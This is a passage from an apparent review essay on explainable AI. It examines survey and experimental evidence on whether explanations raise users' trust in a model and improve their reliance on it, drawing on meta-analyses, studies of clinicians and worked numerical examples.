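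Perceived accuracy may also belong on the path instead of competing with it. In the usual account, users come to believe that a model is competent because they understand it. Rehman's model has no arrow from explainability or understanding to perceived accuracy, but participants who considered their system more explainable also considered it more accurate, with a correlation of 0.545. We can use this to see where the correlation between perceived explainability and trust comes from. The coefficients and correlations in Rehman's results account for

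(0.388 × 0.518) + (0.492 × 0.545) = 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47

of an observed correlation of 0.527. The first term goes through understanding, where 0.518 is the correlation between explainability and understanding. The second and larger term goes through perceived accuracy. Seeing a system's reasons may make people think it is accurate, or people may judge explanations more kindly when they come from a system that seems to be right. The survey cannot tell us which.

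### Why one questionnaire cannot establish cause

Rehman's participants answered all the questions on one occasion, so their answers do not show which attitude came first. For example, the last link in the table runs from users' belief that their trust was well calibrated to their reliance. No other arrow points to reliance, so the standardised coefficient is just the correlation between the two scores, and it would still have been 0.600 if Rehman had used reliance alone to predict that belief. The reversed path is plausible too, because people who use a system every day may decide that they must have good reasons to trust it. Rehman therefore describes the results as associations, not causal effects.

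Differences between products could also explain some of the associations. Participants rated systems of their own choice, and Rehman did not record which ones. A well-made product may have both clearer explanations and more accurate answers, so its users would rate it highly for explainability and trust even if neither affected the other.

In *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 162 nurses in nine Shanghai hospitals who decided how urgently emergency patients needed care. All had used the same AI system for at least three months, so differences between products cannot explain the results. Perceived explainability had a coefficient of 0.385 with the nurses' attitude toward using the system, compared with 0.483 for the system's fit with their work. However, a favourable attitude toward using a system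 is not the same as trust, and nurses who liked the system for other reasons may have rated its explanations more generously.

Asking about everything on one form can also inflate correlations. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and some try to make their answers consistent. Suppose that such habits account for a share m of the variance in each of two scores, and that the opinions behind the rest of the variance correlate at ρ. The researcher will then observe a correlation of

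r = m + (1 − m)ρ

If m is 0.2, two unrelated opinions correlate at 0.20, and opinions that really correlate at 0.30 appear to correlate at 0.44. Trust items that mention explanations inflate the correlation further. The correlation of 0.56 that Schuff and colleagues found between perceived predictability and trust also comes from ratings that people gave in a single session.

Rehman checked for this kind of bias by calculating how well the other constructs predicted each one, using the variance inflation factor, 1 ÷ (1 − R²), where R² is the share of variance that the other constructs account for. Trust had the highest value, 2.82, which is below Rehman's threshold of 3.3. But this means that the other constructs accounted for about 65% of the variance in trust, and the threshold would have allowed 70%. Passing such a lenient test is weak evidence that the bias was small.

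Participants' knowledge of AI and their reliance correlated at only 0.123. A habit of agreeing with everything would have raised this correlation along with all the others, so it probably accounts for no more than about 12% of the variance. A general liking for the chosen system is harder to rule out, because it could raise participants' ratings of explainability, accuracy and trust without affecting their reported knowledge of AI.

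### The correlation across 90 studies

Atf and Lewis combined the results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis to estimate the correlation between explainability and trust. A fixed-effects model, which assumes that every study estimates the same true correlation, gave 0.204. A random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ between studies, gave 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. The text of the paper also gives a figure of 0.194 and describes the relationship as weak in some places and moderate in others. The correlation is weak on the scale that Atf and Lewis cite, where a moderate correlation starts at 0.3.

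Squaring the correlation of 0.196 gives 0.038, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. If both scores are normally distributed, about 56% of people who rate a model's explainability above average will also have above-average trust in it, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

This average covers very different results. Atf and Lewis report that I², the share of the variation between studies not explained by chance, was 78%. They also estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations are normally distributed, 95% of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. Explainability may therefore be almost unrelated to trust in some settings and moderately related in others. Rehman's correlation of 0.527 is above this range, perhaps partly because of the biases of using a single questionnaire.

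Atf and Lewis checked for publication bias with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. If researchers had left small studies with weak results unpublished, the plot would have a gap on one side. Atf and Lewis found the plot symmetrical and concluded that there was little bias. Their conclusion gets some support from the random-effects average, which was slightly lower than the fixed-effects average. A random-effects model gives small studies more weight, so we would expect its average to be the higher one if small studies had exaggerated the correlation.

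A funnel plot can't reveal every kind of missing study, though. Atf and Lewis searched for computer science articles with both "explainability" and "trust" in the title, abstract or keywords. If researchers measured trust, found no link with explainability and left trust out of the title, abstract and keywords, the search would have missed their study, whatever its size.

The rules for including studies raise further doubts. Atf and Lewis started with 1,305 records and excluded those without the main statistics, such as sample sizes and correlation coefficients, and qualitative studies that reported no statistics. Yet they say that 30 of the remaining 90 measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. They also list 17 studies as focusing on data governance and ethics, and it is unclear how all of these could provide a correlation between explainability and trust.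 The pooled figure also does not separate users' ratings of explainability from the mere presence of an explanation, so it is only a rough estimate of how perceived explainability relates to trust.

### Experiments that change the explanation

Researchers can test whether explanations affect trust by randomly assigning people to see different explanations. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 experimental user studies and argues that researchers still lack a coherent account of how explanations affect perceptions, behaviour and real-world results.

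Ayoub, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Combat COVID-19 Infodemic Using Explainable Natural Language Processing Models*, tested explanations for a model that checked claims about COVID-19. SHAP explanations increased participants' trust, but adding the source and evidence for a claim did not significantly increase it further. Only 31% of the participants who saw the source and evidence said they based their trust on this information.

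The explanations seemed to help more with false claims than with true ones. Trust in true claims did not differ significantly between the three conditions (p = 0.118), but a significant result for false claims and a non-significant one for true claims does not establish that the effects differed. Atf and Lewis consider the pattern paradoxical and warn that explanations may inadvertently support false claims. If participants were rating their trust in the model's verdict, however, there is no paradox, because people should trust a model that correctly identifies a false claim.

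*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) varied both the accuracy and the explanations of systems for detecting offensive tweets. Accuracy affected participants' trust more than explanations did. Nonsensical explanations could reduce trust, and faithful explanations did not persuade people to trust a bad classifier. Participants could read the tweets and judge for themselves whether the system was right, which most patients and many doctors cannot do with a medical prediction.

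Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How do I fool you?"*, showed that misleading explanations can lead people to trust an untrustworthy model. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. The participants knew about such decisions and considered these features unacceptable. Some participants saw explanations that reproduced the model's outputs using other features correlated with race and gender. They were much more willing to trust the model than participants whose explanations revealed the unacceptable features. Rudin described this danger with her example of a model that predicts re-arrest.

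The two experiments are compatible if users respond to how plausible an explanation seems. Anyone can see that an explanation is nonsense if it highlights irrelevant words in a tweet. But a misleading explanation of a bail decision may look reasonable, and a user who sees only the explanation cannot tell that the model relies on something else. Improving perceived explainability could therefore raise trust in both good and bad models unless users can check them some other way.

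### Clinicians' trust

Doctors have more expertise than most participants in online experiments, so they might respond differently to explanations. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found ten studies of how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no effect in three. In the other two, trust could rise or fall depending on factors such as the form of the explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues count one study as showing no effect but also describe it as inconclusive. It had only two physicians and mainly developed a way to measure trust.

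The five positive results are weaker evidence than they appear. In a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who perceived an AI's results as more explainable were more inclined to trust it, but this survey has the same limits as the others. Researchers in another study asked pathologists whether explanations had increased their trust, and 70% agreed while about 10% disagreed. People do not always know what changed their attitude, and the question is leading. A third study had ten participants, and a fourth did not clearly report its number of participants or how it measured trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies.

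In a study larger than most, Gaube and colleagues showed 223 physicians X-rays with and without annotations and found that the annotations had little or no effect on trust in the AI. The annotations did help physicians who were not radiologists make more accurate diagnoses, but did not make them more confident in those diagnoses.

Naiseh and colleagues showed four kinds of explanation to 41 medical practitioners who made decisions about chemotherapy. The practitioners found examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than the other kinds, but did not consider the AI more technically competent when they saw them. In this study, clearer explanations did not lead to the belief in competence that the proposed path requires, though the sample could have been too small to detect a small effect.

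### Explanations or a record of accuracy

Since perceived accuracy seems to matter so much, some researchers argue that users do not need explanations to trust a model. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications from the debate over whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus and no trend toward either side over time. The two most prominent authors were London, who puts accuracy first, and Floridi, who wants to add explicability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics.

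London argues that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribe acetaminophen and many antidepressants because trials show that they work, although their mechanisms are partly or entirely unclear. London adds that findings from rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories offered to explain them. An AI system's explanation can also be wrong and mislead the user.

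Blackman and Veerapen mostly agree. They point out that patients already accept idiopathic diagnoses, which name a condition without a known cause. They also argue that when a doctor has no other information about which treatment to choose, an explanation of the AI's recommendation adds nothing, because the doctor could not assess it. The doctor would instead have to rely on evidence that the AI works. They cite research in which the public trusted accurate medical AI more than understandable AI.

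Supporters of explanations reply that a model that was accurate in one setting may not be as accurate in another. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training, but poor lighting in a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it could not grade. The results of drug trials usually transfer better to other settings. Supporters also argue that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows why they chose it, even if nobody knows exactly how it works, and could choose something else for a patient from a group that the trials had barely included.

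Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare a patient with a black box's training data if its developers disclose what those data were. This is a good reply to the point about unrepresented patients. The example from Thailand also seems to support testing a model in each hospital more than explaining its outputs, since the staff could see that the images were ungradable without an explanation.

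The strongest reason to want an explanation is that a model's overall accuracy does not show which outputs are wrong. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 patients. A doctor who knows only this should have 90% confidence in every output. Now suppose the doctor also sees explanations, and the reasons look odd for 8 of the 10 wrong outputs but only 18 of the 90 right ones. Of the 74 outputs with sensible reasons, 72 are right, so the doctor can be 97% confident in them. Of the 26 with odd reasons, 18 are right, so the doctor's confidence in them should fall to 69%.

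The explanations help in this example because the reasons look odd much more often when the model is wrong. If they looked odd for 20% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones, the doctor should be 90% confident whether or not the reasons looked odd, as with the record alone. Misleading explanations like those that Lakkaraju and Bastani tested could be even worse, because they make bad reasons look sensible. A record of accuracy can also be misleading if it comes from different patients, and users often don't have one. Rehman's participants rated how accurate their systems seemed, so the survey does not show how people respond to a verified record.

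In another article, Atf and Lewis describe a tension between explanations, which encourage people to assess an AI critically, and full trust, which means not constantly doubting it. A doctor who checks the reasons for every output may use the model well without trusting it in this sense.

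## Whether explanations improve reliance

Researchers have to observe people's decisions to learn whether explanations help them use a model well, because a doctor may reject a trusted model's output for a particular patient or follow the output of a model they distrust. Researchers also have to know which outputs were right, because an explanation that makes people follow a model more often can improve their decisions or worsen them.

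### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of a user's final answers that match the model's. It includes cases in which the user would have given the same answer without help. To find out whether the model influenced the user, many researchers ask for an answer both before and after showing the model's output. They can then calculate the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed to the model's answer.

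For numerical answers, researchers measure reliance with the weight of advice, which shows how far a user moved from a first estimate toward the model's. Some researchers use absolute values in the formula, which hides the direction of the change. A user who starts at 40, sees advice of 60 and moves away from it to 25 would score 0.75 instead of −0.75.

None of these measures shows whether the user was right to follow the model. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that do:

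- **Switching when the model is right:** of the cases in which the user's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, the share in which the user switched.
- **Holding firm when the model is wrong:** of the cases in which the user's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the share in which the user kept it.

They leave out cases where the user and the model agreed from the start, because these cannot show whether the user relied on the model or on their own judgement.

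Here is an invented example. A doctor and a heart disease model disagree about 100 patients, and each is right about 50 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right outputs | 30 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Switches to wrong outputs | 15 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Switch rate | 45% | 58% |
| Switching when the model is right | 60% | 66% |
| Holding firm when the model is wrong | 70% | 50% |
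| Correct final decisions | 65 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

With explanations, the doctor relies on the model more but makes seven more mistakes. If the model were right about 80 of the 100 patients and the doctor's two rates stayed the same, explanations would slightly increase the number of correct decisions, from 62 to about 63. An experiment can therefore show that explanations improve decisions even if they make people much worse at catching the model's errors.

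With numerical estimates, it is less clear when a model counts as right. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, compared the model's error with the user's first error. Moving toward the model's estimate counted as appropriate if the model was closer to the truth, and as overreliance otherwise. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off but can give odd results. Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old, a clinician first estimates 28 weeks, and the model estimates 33. If the clinician then settles on 30, the final estimate is exactly right but counts as overreliance, because the model's error was larger than the clinician's first error.

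Researchers have not agreed on one definition of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* distinguishes three main views and finds little research on whether they are valid across fields. For example, if the user and the model are both wrong at first but the user ends up right, one view counts this as appropriate reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' rates leave it out.

### Transparent models and overlooked errors

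*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated New York City apartment prices with help from a linear regression model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its coefficients as well. Everyone priced the same apartments and, with one exception, saw the same predictions, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

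In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting their model's output. But they did not follow the model more closely than others followed the eight-feature black box. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

The last two apartments in the test were unusual. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the model's coefficients corrected this price less than those who had a black-box model. For an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price. A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices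 ten times lower, had similar results.

The third experiment measured the weight of advice. In a pilot, participants priced each apartment just before seeing the model's prediction for it. Those with the transparent two-feature model made first estimates closer to the model's predictions, probably because they had learned its coefficients from earlier apartments. This would have distorted the measure, so in the full experiment 1,000 participants priced all the apartments before hearing about any model. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the transparent two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Participants who saw coefficients were also no worse at correcting errors this time.

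Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment, and that pricing the apartment first had made them look at it carefully. They tested this with another 800 participants, some of whom saw a notice that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the notice, people who saw coefficients again corrected the model less. With the notice, the difference disappeared for one unusual apartment and was no longer significant for an even stranger one (p = 0.10).

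Participants in these experiments saw the model's actual coefficients, so the explanation was completely faithful. It also made the two-feature model's outputs easier for them to predict, but it didn't help them spot an error when their attention was elsewhere. The researchers, however, had used the coefficients to work out which apartments the model would overprice. Transparency may therefore be more useful to someone who studies a model before deployment than to someone making one decision after another.

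### Explanations that make people agree

Earlier experiments often found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the models in these experiments were usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with help, but the model alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people copy this model more often would have raised their accuracy.

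Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The model was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Workers who judged reviews received an extra bonus only if they were more than 90% accurate, so they could not earn it by copying the model.

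Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question. On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when the model also highlighted words supporting its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

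These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The model was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would cancel a loss of about five points on the other eight. Overall accuracy could therefore stay the same while people became considerably worse at catching the model's errors.

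Book reviews were an exception. On the ones the model got wrong, people did 5% better with an explanation of its answer than with its confidence alone. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help. Participants learned the right answer after each review, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they had noticed the model's obvious mistakes and become more careful.

Confidence scores are a demanding baseline for explanations, because a user who sees a score of 63% can already tell that the model may be wrong. In the experiment, these explanations added little to the scores, but they might have been more useful to people who saw only the model's answer.

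More recent results also suggest that explanations can change how willing people are to follow a model without helping them tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and there was no evidence that explanations affected responses to right and wrong advice differently. If advice is usually right, following it more often will raise appropriate reliance even when people are no better at judging it.

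Explanations can also make people more sceptical. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 participants classified images with the help of an AI. Those who saw explanations alongside confidence scores were better at keeping their own answers when the AI was wrong, but switched to its answers less often when it was right. Reporting only overreliance would have made the explanations look like a success.

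### Explanations that make checking easier

People may accept wrong outputs because checking them takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people won't check it. Vasconcelos and colleagues use this trade-off to explain results like those of Bansal and colleagues, since following an argument about a logic question can take as much thought as answering the question.

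In five studies, a total of 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, about as often as people found it alone. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could find the mistake by following it.

In the first study, explanations clearly reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. For mazes 25 squares wide, the estimate favoured explanations but was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Explanations also made no clear difference in mazes 10 squares wide, which are easy to solve without help, so a highlighted path saves little effort.

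In later studies, people overrelied more when the path was written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it was highlighted, and about as much as when they had no explanation. When the highlighting turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations for harder mazes and on explanations that were easier to follow.

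These results give designers a reason to care about how easy an explanation is to understand. But unlike most explanations, the highlighted path lets people check the answer, because a path without gaps proves that the exit is right. A SHAP chart showing that chest pain raised a patient's risk score does not prove that the patient has heart disease. Even if the chart is easy to read and completely faithful to the model, the doctor still has to examine the patient to find out whether the model is right.

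Some medical explanations can be checked much as a path through the maze can. If a model highlights a supposed tumour on a brain scan, a doctor can look at that area and judge whether a tumour is there. This check is less certain than seeing whether a path crosses a wall, because doctors may disagree about a shadow on a scan. The highlighted area also cannot help the doctor find a tumour that the model missed.

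### The average effect across studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. The outcome was accuracy on classification tasks, so the results do not separate overreliance from underreliance. Haag reports standardised mean differences, which are the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

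| Comparison | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Explained AI advice compared with no help** | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| **Explained compared with unexplained AI advice** | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| Studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
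| Example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The first comparison covers 4,589 participants and mostly shows that AI advice is useful. The second, with 7,706 participants, measures what explanations add to that advice. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 means that explanations raise accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with explanations will do better than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time.

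Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or from excluding participants after the study had begun. Studies with a higher risk found larger effects, and the differences between the three risk levels were significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). However, only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, and they may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Haag's result for the studies with "some concerns" is also inconsistent, because the p-value is 0.02 but the confidence interval includes zero.

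The type of explanation did not significantly affect the benefit (p = 0.49). This does not show that all types are equally good, because the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include moderate harm or a benefit well above the average. Users did prefer some types to others in Herm and colleagues' experiment with brain scans, where median ratings ranged from 3 to 6 depending on the type. Haag suggests that the benefit depends on how well an explanation fits the task.

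In an earlier meta-analysis of much less data (11 comparisons with 999 observations in total), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect. The effect of explained compared with unexplained advice was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. They estimated that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations may still make a difference in a particular setting even though the average effect is near zero.

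The two analyses also classified confidence scores differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted them as explanations, while Haag treated advice with a confidence score as unexplained. If confidence scores help people, explanations will look less useful in Haag's comparison than they would in a comparison with predictions alone.

### What perceived helpfulness predicts

So far, users' ratings have predicted whether people follow a model better than whether they are right to follow it. This limits how well designers can use ratings to choose explanations that lead to good decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Their reports were therefore partly accurate, but the correlation does not show whether they were right to follow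 the recommendations, because people who follow every wrong recommendation could also accurately report high reliance.

Comparisons between displays also show a gap between how people rate an AI's help and how well they perform with it. On logic questions, 63% of Bansal and colleagues' participants found the AI useful when it gave written arguments that adapted to its confidence, compared with 45% when it showed only its answer and confidence. Accuracy was almost the same in both conditions (p = 0.87). Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that made people think before accepting an AI's answer, for example by delaying the explanation. This reduced overreliance, and participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

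Explanations that people find hard to understand can still be useful. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* summarises an experiment by two of the group's researchers, Cau and Spano, in which 288 participants assessed loan applications with an AI's help. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand, but when the AI was right, they relied on it more if they saw counterfactuals. Feature-based explanations did not improve accuracy. A designer who chose the explanation rated easiest to understand might have rejected the more useful one.

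The ten clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' study seemed better at judging what helped them. They estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with explanations too. The explanations compared parts of each image with similar parts of images from the training data. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, then to 14.3 with explanations.

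The second improvement was not significant (p = 0.6). Nicolson and colleagues used a test meant for separate groups, although the same people took part in each stage. A paired test based on the individual changes they report gives a p-value of about 0.35, so the improvement is still not significant. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most clinicians could have improved more by copying its estimates. Clinicians agreed with the model 70% of the time without explanations and 73% with them, which was not a significant change.

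Individual clinicians reacted differently. Six became more accurate with explanations, two of them by 7.1 days, while four became less accurate, one by 4.6 days. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. But clinicians who agreed more strongly that the explanations had helped them tended to have larger reductions in error, with a correlation of −0.74 between the rating and the change in error.

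With only ten people, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.93 to −0.21, so the relationship could be strong or quite weak. The clinicians gave these ratings after seeing the explanations, so a hospital could not use them to decide in advance who should receive explanations. There were also exceptions, such as the clinician whose error increased most, who wrote that it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its conclusion. Nicolson and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Nagendran and colleagues, in which clinicians' ratings of usefulness did not correlate with how much explanations influenced their prescribing.

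Feeling that a model is transparent may even be harmful if it makes people less careful. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Everyone got advice from an AI, and 102 also saw SHAP explanations. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time. They counted how often each person abandoned a right answer for wrong advice or a wrong answer for right advice.

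Participants made an average of 0.995 harmful switches and 0.6 beneficial ones. People who found the AI more transparent made more of both, with standardised coefficients of 0.173 for harmful switches and 0.174 for beneficial ones. This suggests they were more willing to take the AI's advice but no better at judging it.

For harmful switches, Matschak and colleagues divided the overall association into three parts:

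−0.255 + (0.796 × 0.265) + (0.664 × 0.327) = 0.173

Perceived transparency was associated with harmful switches both directly and indirectly, through trust in the AI's competence and through holding the AI responsible for the outcome. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But people who found the AI more transparent usually also trusted it more and held it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switches.

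Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can encourage overreliance in this way, but their evidence for an effect of the explanations themselves is weak. Seeing explanations correlated with harmful switches at only 0.105, which is not significant with 200 people (p ≈ 0.14). The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, so participants who had followed the AI often may have decided afterwards that it was competent and responsible for the results. Researchers could test whether a feeling of transparency causes harmful switches by comparing people who receive placebic explanations with people who receive none, and measuring both how transparent the AI seems and how often they abandon right answers.

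## When the model contradicts what the user expected

Many researchers believe that explanations matter most when a model's output surprises the user. Herm and colleagues begin their study of medical students with the claim that people who can interpret a model's behaviour are more willing to act on its predictions, especially when those predictions differ from what they expected. A model is also most likely to change a decision in these cases, since a doctor who already plans to order heart tests will probably order them whether or not a model's prediction supports them.

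Herm and colleagues cite two studies in support of the claim, but neither tested it.

### The two studies behind the claim

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, the model predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

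Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw the model's answers for ten photographs. The model got two wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

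The explanations therefore helped students recognise a bad model, which is useful but differs from the result in the claim. Students became less willing to trust the model rather than more, and they judged the model as a whole instead of deciding whether to accept a surprising answer. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, especially as 12 students had noticed the snow without any help.

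The second study, *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020), investigated algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to take advice from an algorithm even when it is better than a human's. In the study, 452 online participants estimated how many calls a call centre would receive on a particular day, received advice from either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software", and could then revise their estimate.

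Some participants had already seen the advisor's estimates in eight practice rounds and learned the true number of calls after each one. The advisor's errors stayed at around 5% or 6% for some of these participants and fell from 12% to less than 5% for others. The table shows the average weight of advice, which is how far participants moved toward the advisor's estimate.

| Advisor | No practice with the advisor | Advisor did not improve | Advisor improved |
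|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 58% | 64% | 55% |
| Software | 75% | 40% | 64% |

Participants relied much less on the software if they had seen it make errors without improving. They relied on it significantly more if it had improved, even though its average error during practice was slightly larger (6.3% compared with 5.5%).

Participants in this experiment saw no explanation of the advice. The software may have disappointed people who expected it to be nearly perfect, but Berger and colleagues did not vary whether its final estimate was close to the participant's own. Their review of earlier research is more relevant to the claim because it cites a 2013 study by Elkins and colleagues, who found that users of expert systems felt threatened by recommendations that contradicted their expertise and tended to ignore them. This suggests that people resist being contradicted, but not that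 explanations overcome the resistance.

### How far a surprising output should change a doctor's mind

An invented example can show what an explanation could contribute. A doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia. A model then predicts pneumonia from the patient's X-ray and notes. The doctor believes the model correctly classifies 85% of patients who have pneumonia and 85% of those who do not.

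Out of 100 patients like this one, 20 have pneumonia. The model flags 17 of those 20 and 12 of the other 80. Since 17 of the 29 flagged patients have pneumonia, a flag should raise the doctor's estimate from 20% to 59% (17 ÷ 29).

An explanation can change this result by changing how reliable the doctor thinks the model is for this kind of patient.

| Explanation | Perceived reliability | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Doctor's new estimate |
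|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 17 of 20 | 12 of 80 | 59% |
| Cites a symptom the doctor overlooked | 95% | 19 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 83% |
| Cites a label the scanner printed on the X-ray | 50% | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 20% |

With a reliability of 50%, the model is no better than a coin toss, so the doctor should ignore it.

The explanation would matter much less if the doctor had expected the output. Starting from an estimate of 80%, the doctor would end up at 96% with no explanation, 99% with the good one and 80% with the bad one. A doctor who treats every patient with at least a 50% chance of pneumonia would treat this patient in all three cases. When the doctor starts from 20%, however, the bad explanation reverses the decision. This difference is the best argument that explanations matter most when the output surprises the user.

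Explanations need not make the doctor more willing to accept surprising outputs in general. Suppose the model's 85% reliability is an average across 900 patients, each with a 20% chance of pneumonia. For 700 of them, the model uses sound medical signs and is 95% reliable. For the other 200, it uses the scanner's label and is 50% reliable. It will flag 161 patients from the first group, of whom 133 are sick, and 100 from the second, of whom 20 are sick. Without an explanation, the doctor can't tell the groups apart and should estimate a 59% chance of pneumonia for every flagged patient (153 ÷ 261).

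With faithful explanations, the doctor could separate the two groups, raising the estimate to 83% for 161 patients and lowering it to 20% for the other 100. The average would still be 59%. If explanations made the doctor more confident in nearly all surprising outputs, they would not help the doctor tell good outputs from bad ones.

The example also shows that trusting a model less after a surprise can be reasonable. The model uses the label for 22% of the patients (200 of 900), but for 38% of those it flags (100 of 261). A doctor who becomes suspicious when the model predicts an unlikely disease is therefore not necessarily biased against algorithms.

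This reasoning assumes that the explanations are faithful. Suppose the model relied on the scanner's label, but a post-hoc explanation cited the overlooked symptom. The doctor would see the same screen as before and raise the estimate to 83%. If the patient really has the symptom, the doctor should raise the estimate somewhat, but the symptom is no reason to consider the model 95% reliable. A persuasive explanation changes the doctor's belief by the same amount whether or not it is faithful, so a misleading one can lead the doctor to trust a bad model.

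### Explaining a disappointing result

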